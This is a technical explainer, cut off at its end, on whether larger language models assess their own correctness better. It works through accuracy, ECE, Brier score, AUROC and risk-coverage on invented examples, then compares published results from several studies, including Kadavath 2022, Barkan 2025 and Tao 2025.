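# Does AI self-assessment improve with scale? Separating accuracy, calibration and discrimination

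## Three ways self-assessment can appear to improve

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Such models can answer questions, solve mathematics problems and write software. They can also estimate how likely they are to be right, for example by adding "95% sure" to a trivia answer. A model's self-assessment is its estimate of the probability that it will do, or has done, a task correctly, and its confidence is the number that expresses this estimate.

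If a model assessed itself well, a doctor could check only its doubtful answers, and a company could let it act unsupervised on the tasks where it almost never fails. Models have become far more accurate over the past few years, but the evidence is divided on whether their self-assessment has also improved. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size). It found that calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that turn out right, improved with size in almost all cases. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared three families of models on programming tasks. It found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling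 the tasks they could do from the tasks they could not, although Anthropic's Claude models did show a trend of improvement.

Some of this disagreement is about models and tasks, but much of it is about measures, because several common ones improve when a model simply gets more answers right. Developers' own publications do little to resolve it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Comparisons across models therefore rest mostly on separate studies, each with its own choice of measure.

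### The basic test

For each task, a test of self-assessment needs the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, and a verdict, which is 1 if the model got the task right and 0 if it did not. The verdict is usually easy to determine, because a program can compare a factual answer with a reference answer, run tests on code, or check the final result of a mathematics problem. Open-ended writing, such as essays and advice, is harder to judge because many different answers may be acceptable, and most research on self-assessment uses tasks with a clear right and wrong.

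Every measure of self-assessment summarises a list of such pairs. But the confidence values in two similar-looking lists can mean different things, depending on when the model gave them and how the researcher obtained them.

### Before the answer or after it

Barkan and colleagues distinguish in-advance confidence, which a model gives before it attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it gives after it has produced an answer. Most earlier research studied after-the-fact confidence.

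Kadavath and colleagues studied both kinds of confidence under other names. Their P(True) measures after-the-fact confidence. The researchers show the model a question and an answer it produced, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it assigns to "true". Their P(IK), where IK is short for "I know", measures in-advance confidence. The researchers had the model answer each question 30 times and trained an additional output to predict how often the model would be right. When asked which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, so in-advance confidence depends on the material the model is given as well as on the model itself.

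Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, state the difference as one between two conditional probabilities:

in-advance confidence estimates P(correct | question)

after-the-fact confidence estimates P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model attempts the same question ten times and succeeds in seven. The best possible in-advance confidence is 0.7 on every attempt, while perfect after-the-fact confidence would be 1 for the seven correct answers and 0 for the three wrong ones. In-advance confidence can distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but not lucky attempts from unlucky ones at the same question, so its best attainable performance is lower. A study that compares one model's in-advance confidence with another's after-the-fact confidence therefore gives the second model an easier task.

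Models may not make much use of the additional information. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. On three sets of questions unlike those in its training, confidence rose after reasoning by an average of about 5 percentage points for correct answers and fell by 3.6 points for incorrect ones. These changes were in the right direction but modest. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their confidence after every step of long software-repair tasks, and again after the models had submitted their work. The final confidence separated successes from failures significantly better than the confidence after the first step in only four of the ten models.

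The distinction is harder to maintain for models that reason at length before they reply. Such a model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and only then state its supposedly in-advance confidence. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step tasks, which they count among the study's significant limitations. This keeps the confidence an in-advance estimate, but it means the newest models are tested without part of their ability.

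### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The model produces this number for every answer without being asked, but it measures how probable the wording is, which is not quite the same as whether the content is true. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example of the false sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word follows naturally from the ones before it. A true answer also gets a lower probability when there are many good ways to phrase it. Kadavath and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by giving the model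 lettered options, such as (A) True and (B) False, and reading the probability of the letter.

The alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or figures. This works with any model that returns text, including commercial models whose token probabilities outsiders cannot see. The figures tend to be coarse. In the models Xiong and colleagues tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Those models are now old, but coarse figures matter for measurement because a model that uses only four or five values produces many ties.

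A self-assessment also doesn't have to be a probability. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 after each of 38 kinds of task, along with other things such as the effort the task had demanded. Researchers can use ratings like these directly to rank answers, but they have to convert the ratings into probabilities before they can check whether they are too high.

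Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add another kind of signal, behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer, and stress that none of these signals can substitute for another. A model may have accurate token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse. A trend that used token probabilities for older, open models and stated percentages for newer, closed ones would change both the measurement method and the model.

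### The measures, worked through on one model

Take a baseline model that answers 100 questions and states only two confidence values, 0.9 and 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |

In the formulas below, N is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the confidence on task i, and yᵢ is the verdict on that task, either 1 or 0.

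Accuracy is the share of tasks the model gets right:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Accuracy here is 50/100, or 0.50. It doesn't involve confidence, but it belongs in the list because it is the base rate of the event that self-assessment is meant to predict.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

The baseline's stated confidence is 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half, so its mean confidence is 0.75 and its overconfidence is 0.25. Barkan and colleagues report overconfidence for each of their models, and it was positive for all of them on the single-step tasks. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that was far too confident on half its tasks and equally underconfident on the other half would have an overconfidence of zero.

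Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling between groups of answers. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. The baseline has two bins of 50. In the 0.9 bin the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, in the 0.6 bin it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the average is 0.25. This equals the overconfidence only because both bins err in the same direction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used ECE as their main measure, with bins of equal width, and credited it to a paper of 2015 by Naeini and colleagues. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of answers in each. The choice can move the result, so ECE figures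 from different papers are not always comparable.

A model can also get a low ECE without any real self-assessment. If the baseline gave a confidence of 0.5 to every question, all 100 answers would fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.5, and the ECE would be zero. The user would learn the model's average accuracy but not which answers to distrust.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to find a scale for judging forecasts that give a probability. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and verdict, and lower is better:

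Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier penalty for an answer given at 0.9 confidence is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong; at 0.6, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The baseline's penalties total 30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.36 = 30.5, an average of 0.305 over 100 answers. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower is better, even though it gives no information. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on accuracy, as the baseline's successors will illustrate.

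Discrimination is the tendency to give higher confidence to tasks done correctly than to tasks failed, regardless of the confidence values themselves. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each confidence threshold, this curve plots the share of right answers at or above the threshold against the share of wrong answers at or above it. At a threshold of 0.9, the baseline has 30 of its 50 right answers and 20 of its 50 wrong ones at or above the threshold, which gives the point (0.4, 0.6). Straight lines from this point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) complete the curve, and the area under it is 0.60.

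The same number has a more intuitive reading, which *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces to a paper that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

The baseline has 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. In 900 of them the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In another 1,200 the two are equal, and each of these ties counts as half. The score is therefore (900 + 600)/2,500 = 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coarse confidence values produce many ties, so leaving out the half credit would lower the score to 0.36 and make the baseline look worse than chance.

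The risk–coverage curve puts discrimination to use. Let the model answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold t, and record two quantities:

coverage(t) = answers with confidence of at least t / N

risk(t) = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / answers with confidence of at least t

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use a curve of risk against coverage to describe a system that can decline to answer, and note that confidence then only has to put the answers in a sensible order. The baseline's curve has two points. If it answers only at 0.9, it covers half the questions with a risk of 0.40; if it answers everything, the risk is 0.50. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises a curve by the area under it (AURC), computed with trapezoids between neighbouring points, and also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. No threshold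 gives the baseline 80% coverage, so someone would have to choose among its 50 answers at 0.6 by some other rule, such as random selection.

### Three successors

Now let the developer release a new version of the baseline, and suppose that one thing about it has changed.

Model A gains accuracy only. It gets 80 questions right, assigning a confidence of 0.9 to 48 right and 8 wrong answers and 0.6 to 32 right and 12 wrong ones. As before, 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers get the higher value, so the AUROC stays at 0.60 and the model is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The ECE nevertheless falls from 0.25 to 0.08, because the share right at 0.9 is now 48/56, or 0.857, close to the stated confidence. At 0.6 the share right is 0.727, so the model is now underconfident there. The Brier score falls to 0.164.

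Model B improves only in calibration. It gives the same 100 answers as the baseline, but assigns a confidence of 0.6 where the baseline assigned 0.9, and 0.4 where the baseline assigned 0.6. Each confidence value equals the share of those answers that are correct, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score improves to 0.24, just under the 0.25 of a constant guess of 0.5. The AUROC is unchanged because the answers are still ranked in the same order by confidence.

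Model C improves only in discrimination. It still gets 50 right and still uses confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, but it now gives 0.9 to 45 right and 5 wrong answers, and 0.6 to 5 right and 45 wrong answers. The AUROC rises to 0.90 and the Brier score improves to 0.215. The ECE remains 0.25, but all of the error now comes from the answers given 0.6, which is far too high because only a tenth of them are right. The confidence of 0.9 exactly matches the accuracy of the answers that receive it.

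| | Baseline | A: accuracy only | B: calibration only | C: discrimination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.305 | 0.164 | 0.24 | 0.215 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy among the higher-confidence answers | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
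| Gain over answering everything | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The higher-confidence answers are those at 0.9, or at 0.6 in the case of model B.

A different model scores best on each of the three common measures. Model B has the best ECE, model C has the best AUROC, and model A has the best Brier score, although model A's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the baseline's did. A headline that "self-assessment improved" would be defensible for all three, and it could mean that the model gets more tasks right, that its confidence matches its success rate more closely, or that its confidence is better at identifying failures.

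Model A is more useful for most purposes because it is right more often, but it is hardly better than the baseline at showing a user which answers to check. Model B's gain helps anyone who has to weigh probabilities against consequences, but a user with a record of the baseline's past results could have made the same correction with a two-line conversion table. A conversion table that keeps the order of the answers cannot produce model C, because telling the 45 from the 5 takes information that the baseline's confidence did not contain.

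The last two rows of the table also need careful reading. Accuracy among the confident answers rises from 0.60 in the baseline to 0.857 in model A, but overall accuracy rises even more, from 0.50 to 0.80. Subtracting overall accuracy leaves a gain that shrinks from 0.10 to 0.057, but this gain also depends on accuracy. If the baseline's discrimination stays the same (60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones at the higher value) and accuracy drops to 0.10, the gain is only 0.043. It more than doubles as accuracy rises from 0.10 to 0.50, then falls as accuracy rises to 0.80. Kadavath and colleagues compared their models' overall accuracy with the accuracy of the answers that had a P(True) above 0.5, and found that the difference grew with model size. Better discrimination would produce this pattern, but higher accuracy alone could also produce it between a weak model and a middling one.

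### The same changes in real systems

Calibration, at least, often changes more or less by itself in practice, not only in invented numbers. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing a model more worked examples before it judged its own answers mainly improved calibration, and improved AUROC much less. They also found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer, assigned badly calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice answers. Flattening all the probabilities with the same "temperature" setting of 2.5 largely fixed this, and it didn't change the models' answers because the most probable option stayed the same. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues found that well-chosen prompts considerably reduced the ECE of the confidence stated by 2023 models, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult.

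Discrimination can also differ on its own. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured a single image-recognition network's confidence in two ways, by the strength of its highest output and by how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. On the 60% of ImageNet photographs with the highest confidence under each method, the error rate was 10% for output strength and more than 20% for variation.

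The clearest example for language models comes from Finlay and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems by several methods. Two of the resulting versions had similar accuracy (0.828 and 0.817) and ECE (0.023 and 0.027), but their AUROC values were 0.508 and 0.811. The first version's confidence was almost useless for finding errors, and Finlay and colleagues interpret its results as those of a model giving nearly the same confidence to every problem. The Brier scores fit that interpretation. A constant confidence of 0.828 would have scored 0.142, and the first version scored 0.143, compared with 0.115 for the second. Timing may explain part of the difference between the versions, since the first stated its confidence before reasoning and the second afterwards. Still, if the first version's confidence had distinguished easy problems from hard ones, its AUROC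 should have exceeded chance by more than 0.008.

A pure accuracy gain like model A's is harder to find, because training that raises accuracy tends to shift confidence as well. In the same experiments, Finlay and colleagues rewarded one version only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 0.751 to 0.833, but its self-assessment got worse on both measures, with ECE rising from 0.137 to 0.162 and AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.528.

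## The case that larger models assess themselves better

Researchers who expect self-assessment to improve with scale argue that recognising a right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. A larger model learns more from its training text, so it should also be better at noticing when its own answers are doubtful. In image recognition, however, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large modern networks were less well calibrated than small older ones.

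### Two sizes of T5

In an early check on language models, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, a Google model, and of UnifiedQA, which is T5 with further training on question answering. For each multiple-choice question, the paper took the probability the model assigned to each option, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and treated the results as confidence. In the table, "mixed" is an average over several sets of questions and "harder" is a single, more difficult set.

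| Model and test | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 11B | ECE, 3B | ECE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, mixed | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.231 | 0.206 |
| T5, harder | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, mixed | 0.769 | 0.816 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| UnifiedQA, harder | 0.437 | 0.479 | 0.222 | 0.175 |

The larger version was more accurate and better calibrated in every row. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the contrast with image recognition came from the training data. Image classifiers learn from a fixed and fairly small set of pictures, while language models have so much text to learn from that extra capacity goes into modelling language and memorising facts.

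They did not think either size was good enough. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, one of their models put almost all its probability on respiration instead of photosynthesis. Training also mattered more than size, since moving from T5 to UnifiedQA at 3 billion parameters cut ECE on the mixed tests from 0.231 to 0.095. Correction removed part of the advantage of size. After more training aimed at calibration and a temperature adjustment, the 11-billion-parameter model still had the lower ECE on the mixed tests (0.036 against 0.049), but it had the higher ECE on the harder test (0.098 against 0.075).

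### Anthropic's models at four sizes

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, made a cleaner comparison using four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. Most of the experiments used models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the differences between them come mainly from size.

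The simplest tests used multiple-choice questions and took the probability a model gave each option letter as its confidence in that answer. Many of the questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. ECE on these tasks fell as the models grew, and fell further with five worked examples before the question. The larger models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that are difficult for language models, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

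These results depended on the question format. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default layout, where the model writes out the whole answer instead of a letter. It was also much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and worked examples did not correct this. When the researchers instead showed one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was again very well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1.

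One finding from BIG-Bench is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that larger models have lower ECE only because they are more accurate. Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for all the tasks, after rescaling accuracy so that guessing counted as zero, and saw no noticeable correlation. If high accuracy were enough to produce low ECE, the tasks with the highest accuracy should have had the lowest ECE. But this compares different tasks, which also differ in subject, wording and typical confidence, so it doesn't show what happens on a single task when a larger model answers more of it correctly.

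#### Judging its own answers

P(True) is a harder test than multiple choice because the model judges its own answers instead of options somebody else wrote, and it tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8k), passages with a missing last word (Lambada) and Python programming tasks. It was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated without worked examples, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs.

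Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that as models grow, they get better at judging answers relative to their ability to generate them. Their evidence is that the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on answers with P(True) above 0.5 widens with size. AUROC is better evidence, because higher accuracy alone could widen that gap. AUROC rose with the size of the judging model, including when models judged their own answers.

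Calibration error may understate the benefit of size on the hardest tasks. The smaller models got almost every GSM8k problem and programming task wrong, so they could be well calibrated by giving a very low P(True) to every answer. A larger model that solves some of these problems has to work out which ones, so the same ECE is harder for it to achieve.

#### Predicting success in advance

P(IK), the in-advance estimate, was trained on the model's 30 attempts at each trivia question. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the extra output learned to give a value close to two-thirds. This training adjusted the whole model. On new trivia questions, the larger models were very well calibrated, and the smallest had the highest calibration error.

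Results on tasks outside the training data matter more for this position. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK) using only trivia questions, then tested them on arithmetic, Lambada passages and Python functions. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three. Knowing which kinds of trivia question are difficult would help little on these tasks, so the trend suggests that larger models acquire a more general sense of what they can do. The largest model's AUROC still varied widely, from 0.606 on Lambada to 0.928 on arithmetic.

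Calibration transferred less well. It tended to improve with size on the new tasks but was often poor, mostly because the models were underconfident. On Lambada, P(IK) was far too low for nearly every passage. Training on all four kinds of task fixed this. The trivia-only results therefore support a claim about discrimination much better than one about calibration. It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows and how much it reflects which questions are hard in general, because a test with two different 12-billion-parameter models found only a small model-specific signal.

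Not every measure of confidence improved with size. Kadavath and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and measured how varied they were, expecting a model that knows the answer to keep giving the same one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, this measure became worse at identifying the problems a model could solve as the models grew. Larger models wrote many different programs that all worked, so varied answers no longer indicated that a model couldn't solve the problem. The improvement with size therefore depends on how confidence is obtained.

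### Evidence from newer models

The 2022 results came mostly from pure language models, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might work less well after further training for a specific purpose, which almost every model the public uses has had. The developers of the nine recent model families that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed did not provide calibration results, so the newer evidence here comes from other researchers.

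The broadest study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. It measured confidence in each response in three ways: the average probability of the response's tokens, the confidence the model stated as a number, and the strength of hedging words such as "probably", as scored by a second model. Larger models generally had both lower ECE and higher AUROC, most clearly with token probabilities and stated numbers.

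To isolate the effect of size, they looked at Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which come in versions from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters with similar training. The 14-billion and 32-billion versions consistently beat smaller ones on both measures, while the two smallest were often close to guessing. The gains levelled off towards the top, and the 8-billion version was already competitive. At every size, the versions with the further training that worried Kadavath and colleagues did better on both measures than the versions without it, with lower ECE and higher AUROC.

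When models expressed uncertainty in hedging words, the AUROC trend partly reversed, which Tao and colleagues traced to a measurement fault. Small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty. The scoring model tended to rate these responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were also wrong, so small models got good AUROC values that did not reflect self-assessment.

Tao and colleagues also found that some accurate models, such as GPT-4.1, were poorly calibrated, while a less accurate Qwen3 model gave reliable confidence estimates. This counts against the simple rule that more capable models assess themselves better. It also makes it less likely that measures of self-assessment merely reflect accuracy.

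#### Lower calibration error and better ranking together

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence together, using questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical examination questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Larger and more accurate models tended to have lower ECE, lower AURC (the area under the risk–coverage curve) and better results on BAS, the paper's own score, which penalises confident errors heavily. Only some of the twelve models have published parameter counts, so they plotted the measures against size for those models and against accuracy for all twelve. In the second plot, "scale" means capability rather than size.

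Three models from the French company Mistral show the pattern within one developer's range.

| Test and measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.109 | 0.202 | 0.287 |
| SimpleQA, ECE | 0.826 | 0.688 | 0.642 |
| SimpleQA, AURC | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| AIME, accuracy | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.433 |
| AIME, ECE | 0.625 | 0.548 | 0.440 |
| AIME, AURC | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
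| MedQA, accuracy | 0.800 | 0.848 | 0.753 |
| MedQA, ECE | 0.114 | 0.064 | 0.111 |
| MedQA, AURC | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

On SimpleQA and AIME, every measure improves as the models get larger. Some of the fall in AURC comes from higher accuracy alone, because a model that dropped answers at random would have an AURC equal to its overall error rate. On SimpleQA, the large model's error rate was 0.713 and its AURC was only slightly better, at 0.68. On AIME, its error rate was 0.567 and its AURC was 0.26, so its confidence was far more useful for deciding which answers to drop. However, the AIME set is small, and the accuracy figures for the medium and large models have margins of error of about 12 percentage points.

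The MedQA rows are more interesting because accuracy cannot explain the large model's lower AURC. The large model made many more errors than the medium one, and its ECE was higher, almost as high as the small model's. Its AURC was still slightly lower, at 0.07 compared with 0.08, as one would expect if it were better at ranking its answers. However, this is only one test, and the difference is within the margin of error.

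Wu and colleagues point out exceptions. On AIME, GPT-4o was more accurate than the small Mistral model (0.117 against 0.050) but had a higher ECE (0.738 against 0.625). Accuracy also seems to matter more than size when the smaller model is the more accurate one. Grok-3 Mini got 85% of the AIME problems right and the full-size Grok-3 only 55%, and the smaller model had a much lower ECE (0.059 against 0.268). All twelve models were badly overconfident on SimpleQA, with an ECE of at least 0.49.

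#### Gains that accuracy does not easily explain

The position would be stronger if self-assessment improved in models that were hardly more accurate. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing this. It compares three small models (4 billion to 20 billion parameters) with four large ones (70 billion to 120 billion) on deciding whether students' science answers met a given criterion. The large models were only about 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate on each of three datasets.

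When the models stated their own confidence, average ECE fell from 0.197 for the small models to 0.142 for the large ones, and AUROC rose on all three datasets. Higher accuracy alone can't easily explain so large a fall in ECE. If a model is overconfident throughout and its confidence stays the same, an extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by one point. On SciEntsBank, which has short science answers, the large models were 3.4 points more accurate but their ECE was 8.7 points lower. On Beetle, which covers electric circuits, they were 3.6 points more accurate and their ECE was 6.5 points lower. RiceChem, which has long chemistry answers, was the only dataset where ECE fell by less (1.2 points) than accuracy rose (1.8 points).

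The AUROC of the "yes" and "no" token probabilities was higher for large models than for small ones, rising from 0.565 to 0.644 on RiceChem and from 0.557 to 0.618 on Beetle, but their ECE got worse on both. The large models ranked their verdicts better but were more overconfident. A third method, which asked for the verdict five times and counted how often the answers agreed, had a slightly lower AUROC for large models than for small ones on every dataset. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues conclude that scale helps accuracy more than calibration. Their discrimination results are more favourable to scale than that conclusion, at least for two of the three methods, but no AUROC in the comparison was high. The average AUROC for stated confidence was about 0.58 for small models and 0.63 for large ones.

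Other papers find similar trends, with similar qualifications. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) tests a method that derives confidence from signs of hedging and checking in a model's written reasoning. It reports that the method's AUROC rises from 0.775 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.841 with the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, and that the AUROC of three other methods generally rises too. The two models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found lower ECE and higher AUROC for GPT-4 and GPT-4o than for smaller models, but attributes DeepSeek-R1's good calibration to its reasoning training rather than its size. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that ECE fell with size in every model family it tested, but attributes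 the fall to rising accuracy.

#### Confidence under rewording

A good self-assessment should also stay the same when only the wording changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models, whose known sizes range from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters, with ten ways of obtaining confidence. It measured robustness (whether confidence stays the same when the instructions are reworded), stability (whether it stays the same for answers with the same meaning) and sensitivity (whether it changes when the meaning of the answer changes).

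They compared each model only with others in its family and found that these measures improved mildly with size, though the trend was often inconsistent between methods and models. On ECE, Brier score and AUROC, they mostly confirmed earlier findings but found weaker gains. They see no contradiction with the earlier studies, which often considered only specific ways of obtaining confidence, such as token probabilities or stated confidence.

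Xia and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between accuracy and any of their measures, including ECE and AUROC. This supports the position in the same way as the BIG-Bench result and has a similar weakness. They pooled ten very different methods, and the differences between them could easily hide a link with accuracy that exists within each one. Sensitivity was low for almost every method, meaning that confidence often barely changed when the model gave a different answer and so mostly reflected the question.

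### Why size might help

Jiang and colleagues attribute better self-assessment to knowledge. A model that has memorised more facts has more to compare an answer with. One that models text more closely should also assign more accurate probabilities to the possible answers, which is already a form of self-assessment. If a model gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% as the capital of Australia, and such figures are right on average, these probabilities also show how likely its answer is to be wrong.

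Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. In their experiments, answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the classifying, so a larger model has a harder task when it judges its own answers. If its ability to check had stayed the same while its answers improved, its AUROC should have fallen. It generally rose instead, so the ability to check must have improved enough to make up for the harder task.

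Work on models that read both images and text fits this account. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of estimating a model's confidence in its long answers. Among models of up to 8 billion parameters, the best methods sampled several answers and compared their meanings. Among models of 26 billion to 72 billion parameters, asking the model whether its answer was true did best, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.70 to 0.73 for the sampling methods. The larger models seem to have become good enough at checking their answers that asking them directly worked better than sampling.

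The stronger claim, that checking improves faster than generating, is harder to establish. Accuracy and AUROC have no common unit, so we cannot tell which ability grew faster by comparing a rise of ten percentage points in one with a rise of 0.05 in the other. The evidence from Kadavath and colleagues supports the weaker claim that checking improves with model size and keeps up as the errors become harder to detect.

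### Which claim rests on which measure

| Claim | Source | Measure | Confidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger T5 and UnifiedQA models are better calibrated | Jiang and colleagues | ECE | Probabilities of the options |
| Calibration on multiple choice improves with size | Kadavath and colleagues | ECE | Probabilities of the option letters |
| Larger models judge their own answers better | Kadavath and colleagues | AUROC; accuracy where P(True) exceeds 0.5, compared with overall accuracy | P(True), after the fact |
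| Larger models predict success better on unfamiliar tasks | Kadavath and colleagues | AUROC | P(IK), in advance |
| Larger models from many developers give more reliable confidence | Tao and colleagues | ECE and AUROC | Token probabilities and stated numbers |
| Larger and more accurate models give more reliable confidence | Wu and colleagues | ECE, AURC and BAS | Stated numbers |
| Larger models know better when their grading is right | Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | ECE, Brier score and AUROC | Stated numbers; token probabilities for AUROC only |
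| Confidence responds slightly better to changes of wording in larger models | Xia and colleagues | Robustness, stability and sensitivity | Average over several methods |

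## The case that they do not

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated. A similar argument about language models is that their ability has grown much faster than their self-assessment has improved. Newer models solve more tasks, but their confidence is hardly a better predictor of which tasks they will fail.

### Predicting success on short programming tasks

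The main evidence comes from a study that Barkan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. Their first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. To encourage care, they added that failing a task it had expected to solve would be a very serious mistake. They then had the model attempt every task separately and compared its predictions with the results.

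The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The researchers ranked the models in each family by capability, measured as each model's average score on four benchmarks, so "scale" here means capability, not size.

Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their confidence was better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed any trend with capability. Claude models appeared to improve on both measures, and their overconfidence fell with every step up in capability. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so part of their improvement may have been catching up.

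The experiment was large enough to detect a substantial improvement. If a model solves about half of 1,140 tasks, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 between two models would be clear, but a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 would not.

### Lower confidence or higher accuracy?

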